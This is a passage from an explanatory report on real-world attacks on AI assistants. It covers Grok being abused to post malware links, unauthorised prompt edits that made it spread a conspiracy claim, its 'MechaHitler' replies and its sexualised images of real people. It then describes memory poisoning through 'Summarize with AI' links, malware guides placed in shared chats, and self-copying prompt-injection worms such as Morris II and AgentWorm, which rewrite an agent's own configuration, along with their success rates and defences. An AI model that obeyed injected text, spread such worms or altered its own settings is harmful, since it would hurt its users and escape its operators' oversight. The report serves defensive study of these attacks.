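The advertisements received hundreds of thousands of impressions, and in some cases millions. These figures count each display of a promoted post, so one person can account for several impressions, and many people who saw the video would never have opened the replies. Gonzales (2025), in *Cybercriminals 'Grok' Their Way Past X's Defenses to Spread Malware*, wrote that the method had exposed millions of people to malicious websites, but the impression figures don't establish that.

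The links led through dubious advertising networks to fake CAPTCHA tests (checks that a visitor is human), programs that steal information, and other scams. The published reports of Guardio's findings include no count of clicks or infections. Twitter spam in 2010 had a click rate of 0.13%. At that rate, a million impressions would produce 1,300 clicks, and only some of those visitors would install anything. The rate is old and comes from ordinary spam, so the real number could be several times higher or lower.

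Within a few days, Guardio found hundreds of accounts using the method, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts, for a total of at least tens of thousands. The accounts kept posting for several days until X suspended them. Suspension is a weak remedy because Grok's reply belongs to Grok's account, so suspending the advertiser doesn't remove it.

### Closing the gap

Tal reported the problem to X and received only unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers had seen his report, according to Digitpatrox's *Threat actors abuse X's Grok AI to spread malicious links*, a repost of a BleepingComputer article. X did not answer BleepingComputer's questions. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X's Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025) describes fixes as under way, but it relies on the BleepingComputer article, which mentions none. X does not appear to have announced a fix.

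BleepingComputer listed possible fixes, including scanning every field of a post and checking links against blocklists before Grok repeats them. Scanning the "From:" field would stop this trick. Checking Grok's outgoing replies would cover more cases, because Grok can also pick up a bad link from a web page or someone else's post.

Blocklists have limits too. Guardio linked the scammers' sites to a traffic distribution system, which chooses where to send each visitor and could show a scanner a harmless page while sending everyone else to the scam. A simpler rule would stop Grok from posting any links under promoted posts. X already bars advertisers from including links, and extending the ban to Grok's replies wouldn't require anyone to judge whether a link was safe.

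Holding Grok to the same standard as users might not be enough. In the original post, which ForkLog embedded in its report, Tal said that X did not scan for malicious links at all. Later reports said only that X did not scan the "From:" field. If Tal's broader claim was right, applying the same checks to Grok would have changed little, and X would have needed better checks for everyone.

### The prompt change of May 2025

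In the early hours of 14 May 2025, four months before Tal's report, someone made an unauthorised edit to the system prompt, or instructions, of Grok's account on X. The edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the xAI statement that IT-Online published. As a result, Grok began to bring up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa when nobody had asked about it.

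xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made the edit got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company's promise to stop employees from editing the prompt without review suggests that the person worked there. Like the attackers in the Twitter takeover, this person misused the operator's own tools.

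The edit was easy to notice, because Grok's answers were public and had nothing to do with the questions. An edit in February 2025 was harder to notice. It kept Grok from naming Musk when users asked who spread misinformation, so the answers stayed on topic and few readers would notice the omission unless they already expected to see his name. Users discovered this edit too, and xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

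A second unauthorised edit within three months suggests that xAI had not done enough about the first. Around the time of the May edit, Grok's replies also cast doubt on the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the edit was responsible.

### The update of July 2025

The next failure began with xAI's own software update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that runs before the language model produces a reply. It brought back outdated code that made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones, according to the xAI statement reproduced on the personal page *Groks instructies*. xAI traced the problem to old instructions, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler",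 according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI took the account's replies offline. The update had been active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. that day.

The mistake gave outsiders some control over Grok's replies, and they didn't need to break into xAI to use it. A user who wrote an extremist post and tagged Grok could expect it to publish a similarly extremist reply.

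Requiring a second employee to approve changes would have been a good defence against the May edit but a weaker one against the July update, because a reviewer could easily have approved an update that looked routine. xAI could have caught the July problem by testing the new version on extremist posts and reading the replies before release. The company said it had standard procedures for changes to Grok on X, so either those procedures did not include such a test or the test missed the problem.

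xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Musk's explanation was different. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, as Maginative reported. Both explanations could be true if the old instructions brought out tendencies that the model already had. In that case, controlling the prompt would reduce the risk of a repeat without removing it.

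### Which promises xAI kept

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks on employees' edits to the prompts and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did publish the prompts, and outsiders used them. In July Willison (2025) followed individual edits in the public files. One told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust web pages or X posts about its own identity. This was a response to a strange after-effect of the July incident, in which Grok gave its surname as "Hitler". Posts about "MechaHitler" had become search results about Grok, so Grok's earlier output had returned as its input.

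Publishing a prompt lets outsiders spot a bad edit, but usually only after the edit is live. Spotting it also depends on the published file matching what the model receives. Upstream code can add other instructions to the input, and readers of the file may have no way to see them.

The other two promises are harder to check from outside. The July incident casts some doubt on the monitoring, since a team on duty all night would have had up to 16 hours to stop Grok. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, more than the safety team reportedly had, although the monitors may have belonged to a separate team.

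### Sexualised images at users' request

In early 2026, Grok distributed harmful content on a large scale without being hijacked. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated. Users then flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in real photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from 31 December to 8 January 2026, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

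The best-supported estimate, from Conger and colleagues, is that at least 1.8 million of these, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a separate sample of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which works out at a similar share of about 43%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated a total of about three million sexualised images. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised.

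CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. This estimate is better understood as the middle of a range, from about 19,000 to 28,000 based on sampling error alone, than as a minimum, which is how Vergnolle treats it. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X had removed a post, its image remained available to anyone with the direct address.

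X responded in stages. On 8 January it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the volume of images. The following week it said nobody could use the account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions closed off the largest audience, but they did not cover Grok's app or website. Users could still make sexual images there in private, so they did not protect someone whose photo a user altered in the app and then posted elsewhere. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters later found Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

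### The regulators' response

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). According to the law firm Katten, the Online Safety Act applies the same rules to AI-generated posts that users share on a social network as to posts written by people. The Act doesn't cover chatbots that interact with only one user at a time, don't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. In February, Ofcom decided that its investigation of X could not extend to xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert.

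Ofcom tested Grok on X in February and March, using its own accounts and devices. In October it narrowed the case to focus on illegal content, after X fixed a separate weakness in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional finding against X as of 14 October. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

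On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform and whether it had done enough to reduce them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The investigation was still unresolved in early December 2026.

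By then the EU had also used its AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the one that already applied to X. The ban does cover images created in a private app, which rules about what a platform spreads may miss. But X introduced its first restrictions within about a week of the surge, while neither investigation had produced a decision after more than ten months. When an incident unfolds this fast, regulators can do more by requiring safeguards before a feature launches than by punishing the company later.

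### Matching the control to the cause

Refusal works best when the request reveals the harm. A user who asks Grok to undress a woman in a photo has stated the aim, and the model can decline. The advertisers asked a question about a video that a curious viewer might also ask, so refusing it would have denied other users a useful answer. In that case, X needed to check the link in Grok's reply, regardless of who had asked for it.

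Neither of these controls deals with altered instructions. The May posts contained no link to block, and Grok made the claim unprompted, so there was no request to refuse. Better defences are a second approval and a test before release, provided that nobody at the company can skip them, and a way to switch off Grok's replies quickly if those checks fail.

X could also have reviewed all the text and images Grok generated before posting them. Conger and colleagues' analysis suggests that this was technically feasible, since they used existing AI models to sort half a million images that Grok had already published. X could have run similar checks before publication and held back the images that failed. A text filter could probably have caught praise for Hitler too. It would have been less likely to catch the off-topic claims about South Africa, which might have looked like ordinary political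 argument, and it would have been almost useless against the February edit, because an answer that leaves out Musk's name contains nothing to block.

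## Planted recommendations in search, ratings and assistant memory

Whoever edited Grok's prompt needed access to xAI's systems, but an outsider can sometimes get a similar result by planting data that a ranking or an assistant later uses as if it were honest opinion. This practice began with false ratings, before assistants existed.

### False ratings

The simplest way to rank products is by the average of everyone's ratings. Suppose a product has 20 ratings that average 3.0. A seller who adds 10 false ratings of 5 raises the average to about 3.67. The same 10 ratings would move a product with 2,000 genuine ratings only from 3.0 to 3.01, so new and obscure items are the easiest to promote.

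Many recommenders are user-based. To predict how much Maria will like a film, they find the people whose past ratings most resemble hers and combine only those people's ratings of the film. An attacker therefore needs fake profiles that resemble many real users. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) created profiles that rated most films close to each film's average and gave the top score to the films they wanted to promote.

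In a test on data from 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, adding 100 false profiles raised the predicted ratings of the promoted films by 1.3 points on a five-point scale. The average number of promoted films in each user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5.

The same attack had much less effect on an item-based recommender, which predicts Maria's rating from her own ratings of similar films. An attacker can't change those ratings. The attack raised the recommender's predictions by less than half a point, and the promoted films still filled an average of only about half a place in the top 40.

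The standard measure of accuracy hardly changed in any of the 24 experiments, so an operator who relied on it would have missed the attack. A more obvious sign was that each false profile rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134. The experiments don't show that false profiles are hard to find, because Lam and Riedl made no effort to hide theirs.

### Manufactured trends on Twitter

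*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) measured an attack on Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey. Hundreds of accounts would post the same keyword within a few minutes and then delete the posts, usually within ten minutes. Twitter's software counted the posts without checking whether they still existed, so the posts that created a trend had often disappeared by the time people clicked on it.

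The researchers studied the attack by signing up a new account for a free-follower scheme that collected passwords. Over six months, the account posted and deleted 563 messages without the researchers' involvement. The messages were meaningless strings of Turkish dictionary words with a keyword attached, which made them easy to recognise. The researchers then searched a 1% sample of all tweets for trends with at least four deleted messages of this kind.

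The researchers found 32,895 attacked trends and more than 108,000 participating accounts between June 2015 and September 2019. In the summer of 2019, attacked topics made up an average of 47.5% of Turkey's daily top five and about 20% of the global top ten. They estimated that 94.8% of attacks reached the list, but a 1% sample can easily miss small attacks, which are the most likely to fail.

The researchers could not measure how many people read or believed the trends that reached the list, but some clearly attracted attention. In September 2018, attackers promoted a slogan telling Syrians to leave Turkey, which set off a genuine controversy. At least five academic studies later attributed the trend to ordinary users. A fraudulent farming company used the method 29 times before its head fled with $129 million. The same groups of accounts also promoted rival political parties, which suggests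 the attackers sold the service to anyone who would pay.

False popularity can reach people who never look at the original ranking. According to Search Engine Journal, a Google vice-president said on a podcast that the company's AI search finds business recommendations by checking what other sites say. If enough of those sites carry the same planted praise, the assistant may repeat it.

### "Summarize with AI" links

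Assistant memory offers a more direct route, because a company can try to place its recommendation in the user's own assistant. In February 2026, Microsoft described businesses doing this through buttons on their websites.

1. A visitor clicks a button labelled "Summarize with AI".
2. The link opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt that the company has written into the web address.
3. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
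4. If the assistant complies, it saves a note in its memory. The visitor gets the summary and may not notice anything else.
5. When the visitor later asks about a related subject, the assistant's software adds the note to the model's input, and the model may favour the company.

Unlike the email that hijacked Maria's assistant, the planted text arrives as if the user had typed it, so training models to trust users over web pages helps the company.

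Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for building the buttons had made the practice easy to copy. The study doesn't show how common the practice is, because email traffic would miss many buttons that people saw only on websites. Microsoft also did not report how many people clicked.

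Microsoft also did not show that the planted notes changed the advice anyone received. Its demonstration used a fictional website and ended when the site appeared among an assistant's stored memories. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a biased recommendation was hypothetical. Microsoft said that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases behaviour reported earlier could no longer be reproduced.

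### Evidence that planted memories change advice

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence, using instructions hidden in documents instead of links. It measured how often an assistant saved a false note about its user, how often the assistant retrieved the note in a later conversation, and how often the note then affected its answer.

When the notes concerned preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved them in 99.8% of attempts. Later questions on a related subject retrieved 92% of the notes, and 54% of the retrieved notes affected the conversation. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 50%. Across the six models in the study, the overall rate was 41% to 74% for related questions but no more than 1% for unrelated ones. A planted note that praises a payroll service would probably affect Maria only when she asked about payroll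 or a related subject.

The models differed widely in how often they saved notes meant to trigger an action, such as uploading files to a particular address. GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of these notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. The researchers also tried some of their attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each. But they had picked attacks that succeeded in earlier tests, so the results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't show how often a new attack would work.

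It is unclear how well these rates apply to the links Microsoft found. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find effective wording. A simpler attack, which put the false note in a made-up user review, worked on GPT-5.5 only about 4% of the time. The companies' prompts were also simple, but the assistant received them as if the user had written them, which should make it more likely to obey. Commercial promotion was also among the easiest types of note to plant.

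An attacker can use public posts to reach many assistants' memories at once. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote social media comments that expressed an opinion but contained no instructions, so there was nothing for a prompt injection filter to detect. An add-on for summarising social media contained the instruction to save comments carrying a hidden statistical mark. In two of four later tasks, GPT-5.5's answers matched the planted opinion 91% of the time. The add-on passed all eight security scanners the researchers tried. The attack affects only people who install the add-on, but a single comment under a popular post could then reach all of them.

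### Malware in shared conversations

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac whose owner had searched Google for a way to clear disk space. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes two results near the top of the page, which led to a ChatGPT conversation and a Grok conversation on the services' real websites. Both conversations gave polite, numbered instructions that included a command to paste into Terminal, a program that runs typed commands. The owner followed the ChatGPT version, and the command installed malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

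The attackers held the conversations themselves, steered the assistant into writing the guide, and published it with the ordinary sharing feature, so they did not need to hijack either assistant. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) explains that an attacker can trim a conversation before sharing it, so that readers see a helpful answer but not the requests that produced it.

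Huntress attributed the high placement to manipulation of search rankings, but the attackers also seem to have bought advertisements. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) reported that repeating the search on 11 December brought up a ChatGPT conversation at the top of Google's sponsored results. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* reported that the link stayed on Google for at least half a day after Huntress published its findings.

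Checking the web address did not help because, as with the Google Docs worm, the address was genuine. The Mac's built-in check on downloaded apps did not help either, because it doesn't inspect commands that users paste into Terminal. People looking for technical help expect to see commands, so the most dangerous part of the page looked normal.

Huntress documented one victim of this campaign and gave no total. Another campaign, in July 2026, affected more than 29 organisations, according to Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*. People who searched Bing for the desktop version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, found a fake download page on Claude's real website. An attacker had made it as an "artifact", a small page that any user can create with Claude and publish. Every artifact page carries a notice that its content is unverified. The fake page was gone by 22 July, but in August Huntress still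 saw infections from the download site behind it.

Attackers have also used shared ChatGPT pages to imitate the service. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), an alert from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, describes a page on ChatGPT's website that falsely announced an outage and offered malware disguised as the ChatGPT app.

### Who is affected, and for how long

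| | Manipulated ranking | Planted memory | Shared conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Everyone who sees the ranking | One user for each successful click | People who search for a particular problem or product |
| Duration | A median of 105 minutes for attacked trends in Turkey's top ten; longer for ratings | Until someone deletes the note | Until the assistant's operator removes the page |
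| Typical harm | A false impression of popularity | Biased advice on one subject | Theft of passwords and money |

A manipulated trend does harm mainly by reaching many people. Twitter had 11.8 million active users in Turkey, so even a small effect on each of them could add up. A planted memory reaches very few people but can last for months. The user may also ask about its subject just before spending money, when a biased answer does the most damage.

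Of the three methods, a shared conversation probably leads the largest share of people to act. Someone who searches for a way to clear disk space already intends to follow instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to interrupt them or invent a reason for them to act. The harm is also the most serious, because one pasted command can expose everything on the computer.

### Defences for ratings and trends

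Operators can look for false profiles or make the ranking less sensitive to them. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes filters that look for unusual users or clusters of similar users, and training methods that give less weight to doubtful data. The choice of recommender also matters, since Lam and Riedl got better results with an item-based version.

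Removing accounts did not stop the fake trends. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) found that Twitter had carried out at least six mass removals since June 2018, and that the attackers soon brought in replacements each time, including accounts created years earlier. Removal can also punish innocent people. Of 1,031 attacking accounts that Elmas and colleagues examined in the earlier study, 486 appeared to belong to real users, most of whom had probably lost control of their accounts without knowing it.

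Elmas and colleagues proposed lowering a topic's rank for every deleted post. This would make the attack useless in its current form without Twitter having to identify any false accounts. Attackers could leave their posts up instead, but then other users could report them and the accounts' owners might notice them. The researchers told Twitter about the weakness in 2019 and 2020, but the attacks were still going on in 2023.

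### Defences for assistant memory

The simplest defence against the "Summarize with AI" links is to limit what a prefilled prompt can do. An assistant could display the prompt and wait for the user to send it, but many people would send it without reading it. A better rule would stop the assistant from saving anything to memory in response to a prompt from a link. The button would still produce the summary the visitor asked for.

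Microsoft's defences include blocking known patterns of prompt injection, and it advises organisations to search their email and chat records for links containing words such as "remember". A company can get around a word search by rephrasing its prompt, but a rule that covers every prefilled prompt applies regardless of wording.

Such a rule would not cover notes planted through documents or web pages. For those, the security company Forcepoint proposes recording where each note came from, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, a note that contradicted an older one would need the user's approval, and notes about payments or security contacts would receive extra scrutiny. The record would have to separate what the user typed from what a link supplied. Otherwise the assistant would label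 a company's prompt as the user's own words, making the planted note look like the most reliable kind.

Automated checks can help decide which notes need approval. Seo and colleagues designed a check that caught 82.1% of planted notes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine ones. If 100 of 10,000 new notes were planted, the check would catch about 82 of them but also flag about 554 genuine notes, so roughly seven out of eight warnings would be false. That may be acceptable if a warning only leads to a question for the user, but it is too many for automatic deletion.

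Telling an assistant not to save notes from outside content works for some models and not for others. The best version of this instruction that Pulipaka and colleagues tested cut GPT-5.4's rate of saving false preferences from 99.4% to zero, and the rate rose to only 2.6% when the attack was adapted to the defence. For Kimi K2.6, adapting the attack raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. The instruction might also do nothing against a prefilled prompt, which looks like a request from the user rather than outside content.

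The effect of poisoned notes also depends on the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five systems and found that poisoned notes affected later tasks in all of them, but much more in some than in others, partly because of how each system processes notes between saving and retrieving them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that saving and retrieving notes eagerly improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also leaves it more exposed to poisoning. Saving fewer notes would give attackers fewer openings, but it would also make the agent worse at those tasks.

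In most assistants, users can open the memory settings and delete notes they don't recognise, which stops those notes from influencing future answers. But few people check, and a note that calls a company trustworthy looks like something the user might have said. Showing the stored note and its source whenever the assistant uses it in a recommendation would help users notice planted notes.

The businesses behind the buttons are identifiable and have reputations to protect, so penalties might work better on them than on anonymous criminals. For example, an assistant's operator could stop citing any site that plants memories. When Microsoft published its findings, Search Engine Journal noted that it was unclear whether AI platforms would treat the practice as a policy violation.

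### Defences for shared conversations

None of the memory controls would have protected the Mac owner, who read someone else's conversation. Huntress advises individuals to use ad blockers, and organisations to restrict scripts that run from the clipboard and allow only approved applications. These measures protect only those who adopt them, whereas the assistants' operators could protect everyone by scanning shared pages for commands and download links before publication. Such scans would produce many false alarms, because harmless technical help also contains commands.

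Operators could also move shared pages to a separate web address that doesn't carry the assistant's name. Anyone with the link could still open the pages, but a stranger's instructions would no longer appear under an address that people associate with ChatGPT or Claude. Search engines could refuse advertisements that lead to shared conversations, since a company that wants to advertise real technical help can use its own website.

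## Instructions that copy themselves from one assistant to the next

A prompt injection can spread if the assistant that follows it also copies it into something that other assistants will read. It can then travel much further than a planted memory, which stays in one user's assistant, or a shared conversation, which people have to find.

Suppose the email that hijacked Maria's assistant also contained an instruction to copy the whole email into everything the assistant wrote. When her assistant answers a client, the answer includes the instruction. The client's assistant follows it and copies the email into a message to a supplier, whose assistant does the same. The stranger sent only one email and never needed access to the later accounts. This is a worm, like the fake Google Docs app of 2017, but it consists of ordinary text that language models copy without anyone having to approve anything.

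For an instruction to spread, an assistant has to read it, obey it, copy it well enough for it to work again, and send the copy somewhere another assistant will read it. This has to happen in every round. Most experiments test some of these steps and arrange the others in advance, so a high success rate is rarely the success rate of the whole cycle.

### Morris II

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented the first demonstration in March 2024. Its worm, Morris II, was named after one that spread across the early internet in 1988. The researchers tested it on an email assistant they had written themselves, so that nothing could escape into a real service.

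The assistant stored all the user's mail. Before writing a reply, it searched that mail for the messages most similar to the one it was answering and added them to the model's input. A hostile email could therefore sit in storage until a related message arrived. The model would then copy the hostile text into its reply, along with contact details from the user's other mail, and the recipient's assistant would store that reply.

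The paper's first version used 50 real emails from one researcher's mailbox and tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The researchers ran 250 queries, varying how many stored messages the assistant retrieved. With 5 to 15 messages, Gemini Pro copied the text and leaked data every time the hostile email was among them, but the search retrieved that email only 5% to 10% of the time. With 35 or more messages, the search usually found the hostile email, but the model followed its instructions in at most 30% of cases. The worm spread best with 20 to 30 messages, reaching a new assistant about once in every two to five emails received.

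A later version of the paper used a larger and more varied collection of emails, 100 from each of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose mail researchers often study. In 3,000 tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the assistant answered a message, expanded a draft, or wrote a new email from a subject line. When it retrieved 20 messages, the worm completed its cycle about 20% of the time in the first two tasks and less often in the third, because a subject line alone gave the search little to match.

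The later version also tested how long a chain could last. The researchers passed the worm from one employee to the next through all 20, in 50 different random orders. More than 90% of the copies still worked up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. The rate also varied by model. At the twentieth step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the worm almost every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had dropped to 64%.

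These chains are less alarming than they look, because the researchers placed the hostile email in the model's input at every step. In a real mailbox, the search would have to find it each time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that "zero-click", the usual label for such attacks, means only that nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. The software must still store, retrieve and process the hostile text automatically.

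The 20% figure is better for estimating spread because it includes the search. At that rate, a carrier produces one new carrier for every five emails it sends to people with the same kind of assistant. If only 5% of recipients have that kind of assistant, it takes 100 emails to produce one new carrier. Many people write 100 emails in a few weeks, and the hostile message can spread through each one until somebody deletes it.

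Morris II could not control who received an email, because the email software set the recipients, not the model. It added itself to messages that the user was sending anyway. The attacker therefore never receives the leaked data, but there would also be no sudden burst of mail like the one that exposed the Google Docs worm. A user who read a draft before sending it would have a good chance of noticing the added text, because it was long and conspicuous.

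Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that compares each new email with the messages the model has just read. A worm has to copy itself, so its emails overlap unusually heavily with those messages. The filter caught every copy in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. It was less reliable on a different collection of emails, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

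### AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users run on their own computers and connect to messaging services. OpenClaw has more than 40,000 active copies. It can run commands and edit files, including the configuration file it reads at the start of every session.

The worm uses that file to give the agent standing orders, which Morris II did not do. The first message gets the agent to write the worm into its own configuration. The agent then carries out the payload each time it starts and passes the worm to other agents in any chat channel they share.

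The researchers tested three ways of delivering the worm: a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message. They combined these with three payloads and five language models and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight exchanges per attempt. A trial counted as a success only if the worm was saved, ran its payload after a restart and went out to another agent.

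Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. The add-on worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for the direct message and 51% for the web page. Agents seem to have accepted setup instructions from an add-on as a normal part of installing it.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Agent sent the worm on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
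| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

The figures in the last column are higher because an agent can spread the worm without running the payload. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to carry out the harmful command after a restart but still sent the worm to others. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Their owners would see no damage and have little reason to investigate.

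In a separate set of 90 trials, no agent removed the worm from the configuration file, and it was still there after five restarts every time.

The researchers also followed 90 chains for up to five steps. Chains that used the add-on lasted 4.8 steps on average, and those that used the web page lasted 4.1. In both, each agent passes on a pointer to the same fixed text, so the instructions stay intact. Direct messages averaged only 3.0 steps, because each model rephrased the instructions and they gradually became vaguer and less commanding. However, taking down a single web page or add-on would stop every agent that relied on it from infecting others by that route.

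Zhang and colleagues estimated reproduction numbers of 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5, assuming that each infected agent meets five others per round. They used the rate of complete success, which includes the payload. But spread depends only on whether the agent sends the worm on, and using that rate would give about 4.8 and 2.8.

The assumption of five contacts matters more. It requires that every carrier keeps meeting uninfected agents that run on default settings, and that nobody is watching while one agent spends up to 24 exchanges persuading another to edit its own configuration. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that human observers, busier channels and differing settings would slow a real outbreak. But a carrier running Kimi-K2.5 would need fewer than two such contacts to keep the worm spreading, so even a large reduction in contacts might not stop it.

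### Defences against AgentWorm

The researchers tested three kinds of defence on four of the models. The weakest was adding written safety rules to the agent's instructions. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and the strictest rules, which barred the agent from changing its own files at the request of outsiders, lowered it to 37%. Once the worm was in the configuration file, the file held both the rules and the worm, with nothing to show which the owner had written. The model often followed the worm, whose instructions were more specific.

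Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped every payload, and the success rate under the strict definition fell to zero. But the agent still saved the worm in 75% of trials and sent it on in 70%, nearly as often as before, because editing a file and sending a message don't require the command tool.

Only a sandbox stopped the spread. OpenClaw can run its tools in a sealed environment that it discards at the end of a session, so changes to the configuration file never reach the real one. The attack failed in every trial with this setting on, as the design should guarantee.

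OpenClaw already includes the sandbox, but users have to turn it on. None of 82 readable configuration files posted publicly on GitHub enabled it. Only 14 files in the collection came from active deployments, and people who publish their settings may not be typical, so the true share of users who turn it on could be higher. The finding still suggests that most copies will run with the default setting.

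The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed system, after the researchers adapted the attack to get past a scanner that checks add-ons. With MiniMax-M2.5, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw.

### Spread between different systems

A worm that works on only one product has a limited number of targets. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) reported one that moved between three agent systems that shared only a messaging channel. The paper left the systems unnamed while their developers worked on fixes. The worm infected three agents in a row within each system, and also in a chain that crossed between systems, with no human involvement after the first message.

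Zha and Wang's worm used a feature that many agents have for routine work. At set intervals, the agent wakes up, reads a file of pending tasks and decides whether to act. If the worm is in that file, the agent spreads it at the next interval without waiting for a user or a new message. Zha and Wang also wrote the worm's text to survive summarising and paraphrasing, which had weakened AgentWorm's direct messages.

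GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both complied 100% of the time, so complete chains are possible. But both models are old, and Zha and Wang deferred much of the detailed measurement to a later version, so the result is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a current assistant.

Removing one permission only partly contained the worm. An agent that could not send messages became infected but didn't spread the worm. An agent that could not write files lost the worm when its session ended but could still pass it on before then. Removing both permissions blocked the worm but also took away most of the agent's usefulness.

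Zha and Wang therefore proposed controlling the order of actions. Their system labels text from outside and any file the agent writes after reading such text. It prevents the agent from loading labelled files back into the model's input. It also blocks risky actions, such as messaging other agents, once the agent has read something from outside. They tried this on one system, where it stopped every attack they had demonstrated.

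They report that ordinary work continued, but an email assistant would be a hard case. Maria wants hers to read a stranger's enquiry and then answer it, which is the sequence the rule is meant to prevent. The assistant would need to establish that she had authorised the reply, for example by asking her to approve it.

### A worm in Word documents

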